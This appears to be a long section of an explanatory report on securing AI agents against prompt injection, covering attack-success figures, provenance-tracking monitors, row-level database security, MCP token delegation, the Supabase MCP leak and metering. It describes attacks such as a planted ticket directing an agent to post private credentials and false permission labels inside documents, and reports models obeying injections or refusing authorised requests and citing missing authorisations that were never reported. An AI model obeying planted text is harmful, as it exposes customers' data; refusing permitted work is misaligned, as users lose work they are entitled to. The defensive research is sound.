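Two months later Anthropic published a card for a newer model, Fable 5.1, and retested Opus 5 alongside it. Gray Swan had enlarged its fixed set and trained a stronger Shade for longer and on more varied attacks.

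| Test of Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Shade on coding tasks, share of attempts that worked | 0.56% | 90.93% (stronger Shade) |
| The same, with a filter on incoming tool results | 0.18% | 18.21% (stronger Shade) |
| Coding scenarios broken at least once, no filter | 13 of 40 | 40 of 40 (stronger Shade) |

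The jump from 0.56% to 90.93% overstates the change in one respect, because the September results for Opus 5 include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In those tests, a classifier could pass requests it flagged as possible misuse for hacking to the older model. But Anthropic reports that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. With the original version of Shade and the same classifier arrangement, the September figure was 2.68%, so most of the rise came from the stronger attacker.

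Fable 5.1 did better on the fixed set, at 1.0% within 15 attempts. Against the stronger Shade, 56.87% of attempts worked, all of them on requests that the older model had answered. Fable 5.1 followed the injection in none of the 2,826 requests it answered itself, but these were requests that the classifier had let through, so they may have contained the milder attacks. The result is still a problem for customers, because the classifier, which guards against a different danger, passed work to a model less resistant to injection. Anthropic has since moved on to Fable 5.2, so these figures do not describe its newest model. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the Fable 5.2 card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

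The most hopeful result in the July card was for browsing, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that this result holds only with Anthropic's "auto mode", which filters incoming content and uses a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. Without those layers, 3.7% of attempts worked. The zero is therefore a result for the whole system, including the control on tool calls, and gives little evidence about whether the model adopts what it reads.

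Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a harder adaptive test in November 2026. Sixteen AI agents acted as the attacker, sharing notes and making up to 320 attempts in total at each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
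| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacking agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When the researchers used weaker Gemini models for the attack, Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. A model that resists attacks now may therefore fail once attackers have stronger models.

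The test differs from real use in several ways. Google had switched off its Gemini models' usual defences, and few real attackers could try 320 times and receive a score for each attempt. Someone writing to Ana's firm would see only the replies, and repeated strange tickets would attract attention. The injected goals were also harmless actions, such as recording somebody's blood pressure during a conversation about tutoring, and a model might follow a harmless instruction but refuse to help with a theft. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, not whether it can recognise a crime. That is the right thing to measure for Ana's firm, because an injected instruction to email a customer would not look like a crime either.

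The premise still holds, because it requires only that injected text can change the next action, and such text succeeded against even the most resistant model in that test in a third of the scenarios. But models differ enough that the choice between them matters more than many policy details. A firm that moved from an open-weight model at 1% to Argon at 87% would have far fewer harmful proposals for its access check to catch.

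### Checking where an argument came from

An ordinary access check does not receive the reason for a request, but a more elaborate one can receive part of it. Several recent systems record where each argument of a tool call came from, so the check receives different information about two requests whose arguments came from different sources, even when both call the same tool.

Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to pay a bill and names the file that contains it. That file gives the recipient's account number, but another document, controlled by an attacker, gives a different one. A payment to the attacker's account would use the same tool and the same amount, so a check on the tool's name would let it through. ToolFence blocks it because the account number did not come from the file the user named.

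ToolFence first passes the user's request to a separate language model that receives only the request and the tool definitions. That model specifies which tools the task may use, what effects they may have, which sources each argument may come from, and how often each step may happen. A monitor then applies these rules to every tool call. The monitor is a Petri net, a kind of diagram in which tokens sit in places and a step can occur only when the right tokens are present. The user's request creates permission tokens. Tool results go into a separate place as evidence, and nothing in that place can become permission.

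If the task needs a step the rules omitted, a second isolated model reviews the proposal and may add a permission. On AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with injected instructions, ToolFence cut the share of successful attacks from 21.2% to 0% with the model Qwen3-max. The share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed fell by 2.0 percentage points. Runs took 1.63 times as long as they did without ToolFence, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL, a stricter design that tracks data through the whole task.

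*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* puts the same thought as a distinction between what suggested an action and what authorises it. A user asks an assistant to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The assistant cannot know the file's identifier until it has searched, so it must take the identifier from a search result. The same result might contain a line asking for a copy to go to a stranger. Using the identifier fills in a permission that the user has already given, while sending the copy would create a new one. In the paper's notation,

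$$\text{Induced}(c_t, O_i) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \text{Permitted}_U(c_t \mid X_{<t})$$

Here c_t is the call proposed at step t, O_i is a tool result that prompted it, U is the user's request, and X_{<t} is what happened before step t. A call is neither permitted nor forbidden just because a tool result prompted it.

The paper's system, SARA, uses an isolated model to look for text in tool results that suggests an action. The model does not judge whether the text is malicious, since attackers know how to confuse that judgement. SARA keeps a record of each suggested action and its arguments for the rest of the task. Calls with outside effects then need support from the user's request or from facts established by earlier authorised steps. An address that first appeared in a suspicious line does not become authorised by appearing again later. Across four main test settings, on AgentDojo and a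 more dynamic benchmark, AgentDyn, no more than 0.63% of attacks succeeded.

Either system could handle the ticket, because customer number 2214 came from the ticket's body and nothing in Ana's request supports it. These results weaken but do not overturn the claim that a check cannot determine the reason for a call.

A record of where a value came from does not establish that the value is right. If an attacker can alter the bill, the account number still comes from the file that the user named, and the payment goes through. Provenance is also harder to trace when the model composes text than when it copies a value such as an account number. Narisetty and colleagues note that a monitor which reads only the inputs and outputs of tools cannot observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument. The body of an email to a customer, for example, may draw on the ticket, the database and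 the model's own phrasing. The same problem arises in tracing whether a private database row influenced a message.

Both systems also use language models for part of the authorising. In ToolFence, one model writes the rules and another may extend them, so the small, fully testable component that Anderson asked for covers only the checking. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and they were not made by attackers who had studied the rule-writing model and tried to influence it, so a result of 0% does not show whether such attacks would succeed.

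### Permissions for one task

Whether a harmful request looks like a needed one depends on how broad the policy is. Ana's job requires access to 40 customers' records, but a single ticket usually requires only one. A policy written for the ticket could allow queries only for customer 2290 and emails only to that customer's registered address. The query for customer 2214's record would then fail.

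In Progent, a system from 2025, a language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the assistant may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call against the rules. The language model can revise the rules when tool results show that the task needs something more. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. By the same account, the rate stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2% when the developers aimed attacks at the model that revises the rules.

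Narisetty and colleagues repeated the exercise in June 2026 with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the assistant and the rule writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, combined them with all the injected goals, and ran everything three times. They also wrote one adaptive attack, meant to get the rule-writing model to treat the harmful call as a normal part of the task.

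| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Progent, adaptive attack | User tasks completed, no defence → Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack (chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Workspace (office) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

The office tasks lower the averages because the small model did not follow the injections there even without a defence. Over banking and chat alone, the attack success rate fell from about 39% to 6%, and to 4% under the adaptive attack. In chat, the assistant also completed fewer than half as many of its user's tasks, and an assistant that completes fewer tasks will probably carry out fewer injected actions too. This can't fully explain the drop, because attacks almost never succeeded in banking, where task completion held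 steady. Progent seems to have separated wanted from unwanted calls there about as well as possible. The defence required roughly 15 times as many language model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, suggest that the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% occurred because their disguise made the injected request too mild for the assistant to follow. They also tested only one attack template on one weak model, so the fall does not prove that Progent withstands attackers who adapt. They leave for later an experiment that would test the argument here most directly, in which the attack uses only actions the policy already permits.

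In the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, each injected goal required a tool from a field unrelated to the user's task, so allowing only the tools needed for that task would have blocked every one of these goals. The results are strong evidence that models adopt injected text, but the experiment did not test harmful calls that resemble the ones a task needs.

Narrow permissions can prevent less harm when the user lets the text decide more of what the assistant does. Suppose the writer of the ticket asks for their own record, rather than customer 2214's, to be sent to a new address because they have lost access to their old mailbox. Either a real customer or someone who has broken into the customer's account could send this request. If the firm's policy lets support workers act on it, the wanted call and the harmful one have the same tool, customer, origin and stated reason. They differ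 only in who wrote the ticket, and no record of the assistant's session contains that information. The firm can forbid the action, or confirm the change through the old address or by telephone, but these measures change the task.

Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks in which the user wants untrusted text to drive the assistant's actions as the deepest open problem in the area. For example, a user may ask the assistant to read an email and add it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes similar cases, in which a user tells the assistant to do whatever an outside document requests. A request such as "Deal with this ticket" is uncomfortably close to the cases it excludes.

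The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action. Ana might well notice a new address if that were all the assistant showed her, but Li and colleagues observe that users accept the vast majority of such prompts and that frequent prompts make users less attentive. Approval works best when the policy is narrow enough that the assistant rarely has to ask.

### What blocking cannot repair

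An access check can block a call that the model should not make, but it doesn't help when the model omits a call it should make. This matters for prompt injection because a model that has learned to distrust the text it reads may also ignore requests it should follow.

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures both failures together, using 135 pairs of scenarios set in an invented consulting firm. In one pair, a user asks the assistant to read a memo and complete its action items, one of which is to send a client's contact list to a member of staff. The assistant should send the list if a verified colleague wrote the memo, but not if an unverified outsider wrote the same words. Other pairs keep the request the same and change the user's permissions. A model passes a pair only if it handles both scenarios correctly, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

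The researchers tested ten models in April and May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied what they told the model about who wrote each document and which permissions were in force.

| Information given to the model | Both halves right | Acted in both | Acted in neither | Acted only where it should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
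| Author of each document | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| List of permissions | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
| Both | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

With no information, the model receives the same input in both halves and can pass only if it happens to answer differently each time. Real assistants can lack this information too. Siu and colleagues inspected the code of four open-source assistants from one family, OpenClaw and its relatives, and found that none gives the model a stable identity for the user or a list of what the user may do. Once the software accepts a message, the model cannot reliably tell a user's request from one inside a document.

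The researchers then calculated that a perfect check, blocking every unauthorised call, would raise a fully informed model's score from 49.3% to 62.9%, because the pairs in which it had acted in both halves would become passes. The other 37.1% would still fail, because in those pairs the model never made the authorised call. Some of the shortfall comes from the test, which cut runs off after five rounds. With those runs excluded, the models completed 66.7% of authorised requests.

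In an audit of 500 such failures, the model refused in 22% because the material seemed sensitive, without referring to anyone's permissions. In another 12%, it claimed that an authorisation was missing when the software had not reported this. The errors also varied by model. GPT-5.4 and three others refused nearly every unauthorised request but completed only 33% to 61% of the authorised ones, while Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the authorised requests but refused only 32% of the unauthorised ones. A perfect access check would therefore help Grok a great deal but would hardly help GPT-5.4, which already refuses nearly every unauthorised request.

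The perfect check is partly hypothetical. Software can look up a user's permissions in a list. But to determine whether a colleague or an outsider wrote the memo behind a call, the check must identify which text caused the call, and Siu and colleagues note that no access list contains this information. They treat their result for the pairs that depend on who wrote the memo as an upper bound, which systems that track the origin of data may approach.

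The firm's ticket system records which account sent each message, and the application can show the model that record as a label above the text. In the pairs that depended on who wrote a document, such labels raised the average score from 6.2% to 49.6%. But the model receives the label as text, which an attacker can also write. When the researchers put a false label or a false grant of permission inside a document, the models acted on it in 25 of 300 runs, though six of the ten never did.

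## Whether row-level permissions hold when a model asks for the data

A false grant of permission in a ticket may lead the model to request customer 7301's row for Ana, but this doesn't change the result if the database itself determines which rows she may read. Databases can do this through row-level security, which limits the rows a principal can read or change. Of the firm's five aims, the second (the rows of Ana's 40 customers and none of the other 9,960) is probably the one an access check serves best, though much depends on how the assistant connects to the database.

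### How the database filters the rows

PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a chapter of the manual for a widely used open-source database, has an example close to Ana's case. Suppose the customer table has a column, `assigned_to`, that contains the database user name of the responsible support worker. An administrator then needs two statements:

```
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

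CREATE POLICY own_customers ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO support
  USING (assigned_to = current_user);
```

The first statement turns the feature on for the table. The second lets members of the role `support`, a named group of database users, read a row only if the expression after `USING` is true for that row. `current_user` is the name under which the query runs.

Now the model, following a planted instruction, writes this query:

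```
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 7301;
```

As Arch Linux's *CREATE POLICY* explains, the database adds the policy's expression to any query that refers to the table. The effect is as if the model had written:

```
SELECT name, email FROM customers
WHERE assigned_to = 'ana' AND customer_id = 7301;
```

Customer 7301 belongs to a colleague, so the result is empty. The database also evaluates the policy before any condition or function in the user's query. Otherwise a query could call a function that logs every row it receives, and the function would run on forbidden rows before the policy removed them.

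The model gets an empty result and no error message, so it may tell Ana that customer 7301 doesn't exist. If she asks how many customers the firm has, the database counts the rows she can see and returns 40. Both answers are wrong, but neither discloses anything. For jobs where a silent omission would be dangerous, such as backups, PostgreSQL has a setting that raises an error whenever a policy would filter the result.

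The reason this works against a fully misled model is easy to state. Let R be the rows in the table, P(r, u) the policy's verdict on row r for user u, and q any query at all. Then

$$\text{result}(q, u) = q(\{\, r \in R : P(r, u) \,\})$$

The right-hand side does not depend on why the model wrote q. The database computes the answer to any query from the same 40 rows, so changing any of the other 9,960 does not affect Ana's result. The database can prevent information from flowing from those other rows because it withholds them before the assistant can use them. No monitor could enforce this absence of flow exactly for a row the assistant had already read.

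The guarantee covers only rows outside Ana's permission, so the ticket that asked for customer 2214's record would still succeed.

The query must also run as Ana, and the model must be unable to switch to another user. The manual's demonstration switches users with a single command, `set role`. If the application logs in with a powerful account and then switches to Ana, a model that can send arbitrary commands might switch back. It is safer to open the connection with an account that has only Ana's rights.

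### Whose identity the query carries

The firm can connect the assistant to the database under three kinds of identity.

| Identity on the connection | Rows a misled model can reach from Ana's conversation | Who appears in the database's log |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's, through a delegated token | Her 40 | Ana, and possibly the assistant acting for her |
| The assistant's own account | Every row the assistant needs for any support worker, perhaps all 10,000 | The assistant |
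| A shared service account | Every row that any program using the account needs | The account, with no sign of which program or person used it |

The assistant's own account is the right choice for a job that no particular person started, such as a nightly report, and the administrator can give that account a narrow policy. It is a poor choice for answering Ana because the database then applies the assistant's permissions instead of hers.

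In practice, servers often use a single credential. Grafana's official Model Context Protocol (MCP) server took a service account token from its configuration, GitHub's a personal access token and Stripe's a secret key (peteski22, 2025, *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*). GitHub's token belongs to a person, so a developer who runs the server alone keeps her own rights, but if several people share that server, they all act with the rights of whoever created the token. The November 2025 MCP specification allows for this. Under its rules, a server that communicates with the assistant through a local program connection should take its credentials from its environment.

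Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July revision, forbids an MCP server from carrying Ana's identity further by forwarding her assistant's token to another service. The server must also accept only tokens issued specifically for it. The client names the intended server when it requests a token, and the server checks that name. If the firm's services accepted one another's tokens, anyone who took over the ticket server could collect Ana's token there and present it to the customer database.

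A server that needs another service must therefore obtain a second token. It can get one through token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693, without making Ana log in again.

1. Ana's assistant calls the MCP server with a token that is valid only there.
2. The server presents that token to an authorisation server, identifies itself, and requests a token for the customer database on Ana's behalf.
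3. The authorisation server decides whether this MCP server may act for Ana there. If so, it issues a new token that names her and can also name the server acting for her.
4. The software in front of the database validates the new token and runs the query as Ana, so the row policy applies to her.

MCP leaves much of this to each developer. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (May 2026) reported that there was an open request for the protocol to support token exchange explicitly, and that every company connecting its own systems was improvising at this point. Glama's *ADR-005* describes one such plan, for the file-sharing system Nextcloud. The plan never forwards tokens that lack the right audience and offers token exchange as an option, but by default it uses a token that names both the MCP server and Nextcloud as valid recipients. Such a token still identifies Ana, and a thief could use it at either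 one.

Delegation has a further problem in long tasks. An agent may keep working long after the user's last action, as Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. The July revision explains how a client can request refresh tokens, which renew access without a new login. It also advises clients to keep the permissions they have already requested when they ask for more. This avoids repeated approvals, but a session's permissions will tend to grow and may be much wider than the current step needs by the end of a long task.

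Even a perfectly delegated token gives the assistant everything Ana has, which may be too much. The better rule is the overlap of the two sets of rights:

$$R_{\text{effective}} = R_{\text{user}} \cap R_{\text{agent}}$$

Say the firm lets the assistant process records only for the 6,000 customers who have agreed to automated handling, and 37 of them are Ana's. If access requires both Ana's and the assistant's permission, the assistant can read only those 37 customers' rows for her. If only Ana's permissions counted, the assistant could also read the rows of three customers who never agreed. If only the assistant's permissions counted, Ana could ask it for the rows of any of 5,963 customers who belong to her colleagues. The assistant would then be a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Requiring both permissions also prevents a manager who can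 delete records from doing so through the assistant, because the assistant has no permission to delete them.

PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with OR, so a row is visible if any one of them permits it. An administrator who gave the connection both Ana's policy and the assistant's as ordinary policies would accidentally expose 6,003 rows. To expose only the 37 rows that both policies permit, the administrator has to declare the assistant's policy "restrictive", because PostgreSQL combines restrictive policies with AND.

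### The Supabase case

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed that an AI agent can leak private data when it connects to a database through a role exempt from row-level security. They used an open-source MCP server published by Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases for developers. In the scenario Willison describes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, a developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The agent connects as `service_role`, which has this exemption. One ticket, written by an attacker, contains an instruction to read the table `integration_tokens`, which holds private credentials, and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. If the agent complies, the attacker can read the credentials in their own ticket.

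The untrusted text came in and the private data went out through the database, so the attack needed no email or web request. Willison noted that most attacks of this kind need a user to combine several MCP servers, whereas this server could supply private data, untrusted text and a route out by itself. He also credited Supabase with recommending a read-only mode, which would have blocked that route by stopping the agent from writing the new message.

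Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) disputed part of this account. The company wrote that its MCP server did not bypass row-level security and that the policies "remain fully enforced", although a server may operate with higher privileges, as this one had. It added that there had been no reports of customers losing data this way. On Hacker News, a commenter writing for Supabase complained that General Analysis had neither followed Supabase's disclosure process nor answered its messages.

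The two technical accounts are compatible. PostgreSQL applied its rules correctly, and one of those rules lets an exempt role see every row. If the agent had connected as an ordinary user with no right to `integration_tokens`, the same instruction in the same ticket would have exposed nothing from that table. The demonstration therefore shows no flaw in row-level security as a mechanism, but it does show that having policies does not protect a database from every program that connects to it. A developer who had written careful policies might well have assumed that it did.

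The absence of reported leaks is weak evidence of safety, because a leak generally leaves no trace, as Lampson observed in 1973. Supabase did not rely heavily on this evidence, and it conceded that its guardrails had reduced the risk without removing it. The guardrails included warnings wrapped around query results, which the company had tested on less capable models, and experiments with classifiers. Its main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. That advice suits a developer building an application, but Ana's assistant needs live records to be useful. An MCP server that would use a project's existing row policies is more relevant to her, and Supabase lists it as planned work.

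### Asking the model to apply the permissions

A developer could instead give the model the policy and rely on it to write only permitted queries. Fei and Yang (2026) tested how well this works in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*. Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in ordinary language into an SQL database query. The researchers took three existing sets of such questions and had a language model invent plausible job roles for each of 53 databases, listing the columns and operations open to each role. Four people with database experience reviewed the roles. Pairing questions with roles gave 21,502 test cases. In each, the model being tested received the question, the database's structure and the role's policy, and had to write a permitted query or refuse.

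A violation is a case where the model wrote a query when it should have refused, or wrote one that broke the policy. The table gives violations as a percentage of all cases, including those where the question was permitted.

| | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of questions the role may not ask* | *47%* | *65%* | *76%* |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
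| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |

Spider is the easiest of the three sets, and LiveSQLBench, which imitates large company databases, is the hardest. A model that never refused would score roughly the figure in the top row. Snowflake-R1-7b, a model specialised for SQL, came close to that on Spider and BIRD. In one case its reasoning correctly identified that the request required changing a record, which the policy prohibited, and it then wrote a query that only read the data. Violations were also more frequent on questions that required joining more tables.

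These rates overstate how often models try to read forbidden data. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations in 1,534 questions, but in 126 of them its query used only permitted columns. In those cases, the model should have refused but answered a different question instead. A database would run such a query without revealing a forbidden column, though the answer might badly misinform the user. The model tried to read data outside the role's permissions in only the other 69 or so.

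Hiding forbidden columns from a model does not reliably stop it from querying them, because it can guess column names such as "email". When Fei and Yang hid the columns in tests on BIRD, DeepSeek V3.2 Coder produced the correct answer to a forbidden question 54 times, down from 329. But GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. It often answered from the remaining columns, and in 144 cases its query named a real column that the prompt had left out, up from 69 when the prompt showed every column.

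After the researchers trained Llama3-SQLCoder-8B on examples of permitted and forbidden questions, its violation rate on Spider fell from 50.4% to 5.6%, but it wrongly refused a permitted question in 20.4% of cases, up from none.

The main benchmark covers permissions for columns and operations. Only a small trial, with 298 cases from five databases, covers rows. GPT-5 violated the policy in 2.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.8%, while each wrongly refused in more than 9%. GPT-4o-mini violated it in 26.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 Coder in 50.3%.

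In an earlier study, *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) compared ways of organising the task. They gave each database four roles with progressively less access and tested small or older models on about 55,000 questions. In one design, a single model decided whether to allow the request and wrote the query. In another, one model wrote the query and a second checked it against the policy. With GPT-4o-mini in both positions, the two-model design caught 86% of forbidden requests on Spider, against 71% for the single model. On BIRD it caught 95%, but more than a fifth of its refusals there were mistaken.

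Longer policies made every design worse. The researchers scored refusals by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of forbidden requests a system refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. On BIRD, the two-model design's score fell from 0.90 with the shortest policies to 0.69 with the longest, and a specially trained Mistral-7B's fell from 0.77 to 0.55. A sizeable firm's policies are likely to be longer and untidier than those in a benchmark, so these designs may do worse in practice. A database's row filter does not become less accurate when an administrator adds a rule, although the administrator may make more mistakes as the rules multiply.

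All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better, but a database would still enforce the policy much more reliably. In a firm that ran 5,000 queries a day, a model that broke the policy once in a thousand queries would break it five times a day. Neither study tested attempts to deceive the model. Both teams also got the correct answers for their tests from ordinary software that extracts the tables and columns from a query and compares them with the policy, which is already most of what an access check does.

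Fei and Yang argue that the database, not the model, should enforce permissions. They say the model's understanding of the policy still matters because, when the database rejects a query, the user is safe but has no answer. A model that understands the policy can refuse at once or find a permitted query that does the job.

Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, get some of that benefit without relying on the model's judgement. A language model writes by choosing each next piece of text from a list of scored candidates. Their software follows the grammar of the unfinished query and, wherever a column name is due, removes forbidden columns from the list. A policy can also allow a column in one position only, so that the model may write `AVG(salary)` but not `salary` by itself. If no permitted column is left,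 the system refuses.

No query broke the policy in tests with three open models on three sets of questions. On one of those sets, built from the data of Klisura and colleagues, the two-model check let through between 0.5% and 28.8%, depending on the model. The guarantee applies only to single queries in a limited part of SQL, so it does not stop someone from working out one salary from several permitted averages. The method also needs access to the model's candidate scores, so the researchers could not apply it to the commercial models they used for comparison. A permitted query may still be wrong. The largest model correctly answered 48.2% of the permitted questions on the researchers' version of Spider and 18.2% on their version of BIRD.

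### Exempt roles, constraints and functions

The PostgreSQL manual documents most of the row filter's gaps. Superusers, roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute and, normally, a table's owner all skip the policies. Bytebase's *Common Postgres Row-Level-Security footguns* lists the owner's exemption as a common mistake, in which an administrator enables row-level security but omits FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY, the extra command that applies the policies to the owner. If the firm's application created the customer table and the assistant uses the same account, the policy for Ana has no effect. Row-level security is also off by default on a new table, so anyone with ordinary permission to read the table can read every row. The firm can test for all these faults by connecting exactly as Ana's assistant does and counting the customers returned.

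Constraints can reveal rows that the filter hides. Suppose the table requires every email address to be unique and Ana may add customers. The assistant tries to add a customer, and the database rejects the email address as a duplicate, although no row visible to Ana contains it. Ana now knows that one of her colleagues has a customer who uses that address. The database has to check all rows to enforce uniqueness, so such checks always bypass the policies. Each attempt reveals only whether one address is in the table, but an assistant can make many attempts quickly.

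Functions can leave a larger gap in row-level permissions. A "security-definer" function runs with the privileges of the person who defined it, not those of the caller. Developers use these functions to give people a narrow view of data they can't otherwise read. If the firm gives its assistant a security-definer function that takes a customer number and returns a summary, the function may return customer 7301's summary to Ana unless its developer wrote a separate check into it.

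The filter can also fail at the moment a permission changes. Suppose the firm keeps assignments in a separate table, which the policy consults. An administrator moves customer 2214 from Ana to a colleague and, in the same transaction, adds a confidential note to the customer's row. Before the transaction commits, the assistant runs a query that locks the row for editing. The query waits for the commit and fetches the new version of the row, but checks it against the assignments from when the query began, so Ana receives the note even though she no longer has permission to see it. The manual gives several remedies and recommends policies that, like the one with `assigned_to`, depend only on values in the row itself.

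Row-level permissions occasionally fail because of a flaw in the database software. According to Bytebase, until a fix in May 2019, a user could read sampled values from protected rows through the statistics that PostgreSQL collects to plan queries.

### Documents and search indexes

Much of what Ana's assistant needs is in contracts, emails and meeting notes, which have no rows to filter. Assistants usually find such material through a search index, which stores copies of passages from each document and returns those closest in meaning to a question. The copies are outside the system that holds the originals, so that system's permissions no longer protect them.

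Permission-aware retrieval restores the protection by storing each passage with a record of who may read its document. The search should use this record to filter the passages before ranking them. If it first picks the ten closest passages and then discards those Ana may not read, she could get none, even though useful passages that she may read are ranked lower.

The stored permissions are a copy and can be out of date. If the index updates its permissions every night and a manager withdraws Ana's access to a contract at nine in the morning, the assistant can keep quoting the contract to her all day. Before adding passages to the context, the application can check in the original system whether Ana may still open each document. This adds some delay, but the application only has to check the few passages the search selected.

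Such a check can fail because of an ordinary bug, as one did in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Companies can label emails and files as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing them. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails in its answers. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. A week later, Microsoft said that it was rolling out a fix, that some customers had confirmed it worked, and that it expected to finish by 24 February.

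Both folders belong to the user's own mailbox, so Copilot was probably summarising emails for people who could already open them. The failure was in the rule about what the assistant may process, not in the permissions between users. It required neither an attacker nor a misled model, and it was easy to miss because the policy worked in other folders. A monitor must always be invoked, but this one was in effect not invoked for two folders. Office365ITPros said that checking Sent Items seems an easy test to run before release, since confidential messages routinely end up there.

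### One context, several users

Everything so far assumes that one person reads the assistant's answers. Suppose instead that Ana and her colleague Ben use the assistant in a shared chat channel. Ana asks about customer 2214's refund. The database checks her permission and returns the row, which stays in the model's context. Ben then asks for a summary of the morning's refunds. The model can answer from the context, so it sends no query and the database doesn't check Ben's permission. Ben learns about customer 2214's refund, even though the database would have refused him that row.

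The strict solution is to apply the overlap rule to everyone who can read the channel, so the assistant may load only rows that all of them may see. In Ana's firm each customer has one responsible worker, so any two support workers have no rows in common and the assistant could look up nothing for them in a shared channel. It is more practical to keep a separate context for each user and send answers that contain customer data privately. The assistant's memory needs the same separation. A note it saved about customer 2214 while working for Ana should carry a record of who may read that customer's row, and the application should check that record before loading the note into a conversation with Ben.

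## What metering limits

The database can restrict Ana to her 40 customers, but it does not limit how often her assistant reads their rows or how much of that data the assistant passes on. Metering sets these limits, which are the firm's third aim.

The meter can count calls, rows, bytes, money or tokens (the short pieces of text providers use to bill for a model's work), and a limit on one may not limit the others. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a paper on attacks that waste an agent's resources, allows each task 100 calls to the model and 400 calls to tools. If each tool call can return 25 rows, 400 calls can return 10,000, enough to copy the firm's entire customer table. A limit on rows would prevent that, but it would not limit the length of an email.

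*Persistent Billable State* (2026) deals with attacks that run up the victim's bill, and combines several limits in three presets.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |

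A meter can count a call before it runs, but often it cannot determine the price until afterwards. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, describes a gateway, LiteLLM, that calculates the cost of a call only after it returns, so it can reject only the next one. Spending can therefore exceed the limit by the cost of one call, or of several if they run concurrently. When the limit is on rows, the firm can avoid the overshoot by adding a maximum to each query before the database runs it.

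### A bucket that refills

A common metering rule is the token bucket, which comes from computer networking. (Its "tokens" are just units of whatever the meter counts.) The bucket holds at most b units and refills at a rate r. Each request removes the units it uses, and the meter refuses any request for more than the bucket contains. A user who starts with a full bucket can take b units at once, and the refill adds at most rT over a time T, so the most that can pass is

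$$b + rT$$

Suppose the assistant connects through a service account that can read all 10,000 customers, and the firm sets b at 20 rows and r at 100 rows a day. Someone who wants the whole table can take 20 rows immediately but needs 99.8 days to get the other 9,980.

The same meter hardly protects Ana's own customers. Anyone who takes over her conversation can read 20 of her 40 rows at once and the other 20 in less than five hours. The firm could lower the rate, but the limit must still allow Ana's ordinary work, and on a busy day she may need 30 of the 40 rows.

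### Small secrets

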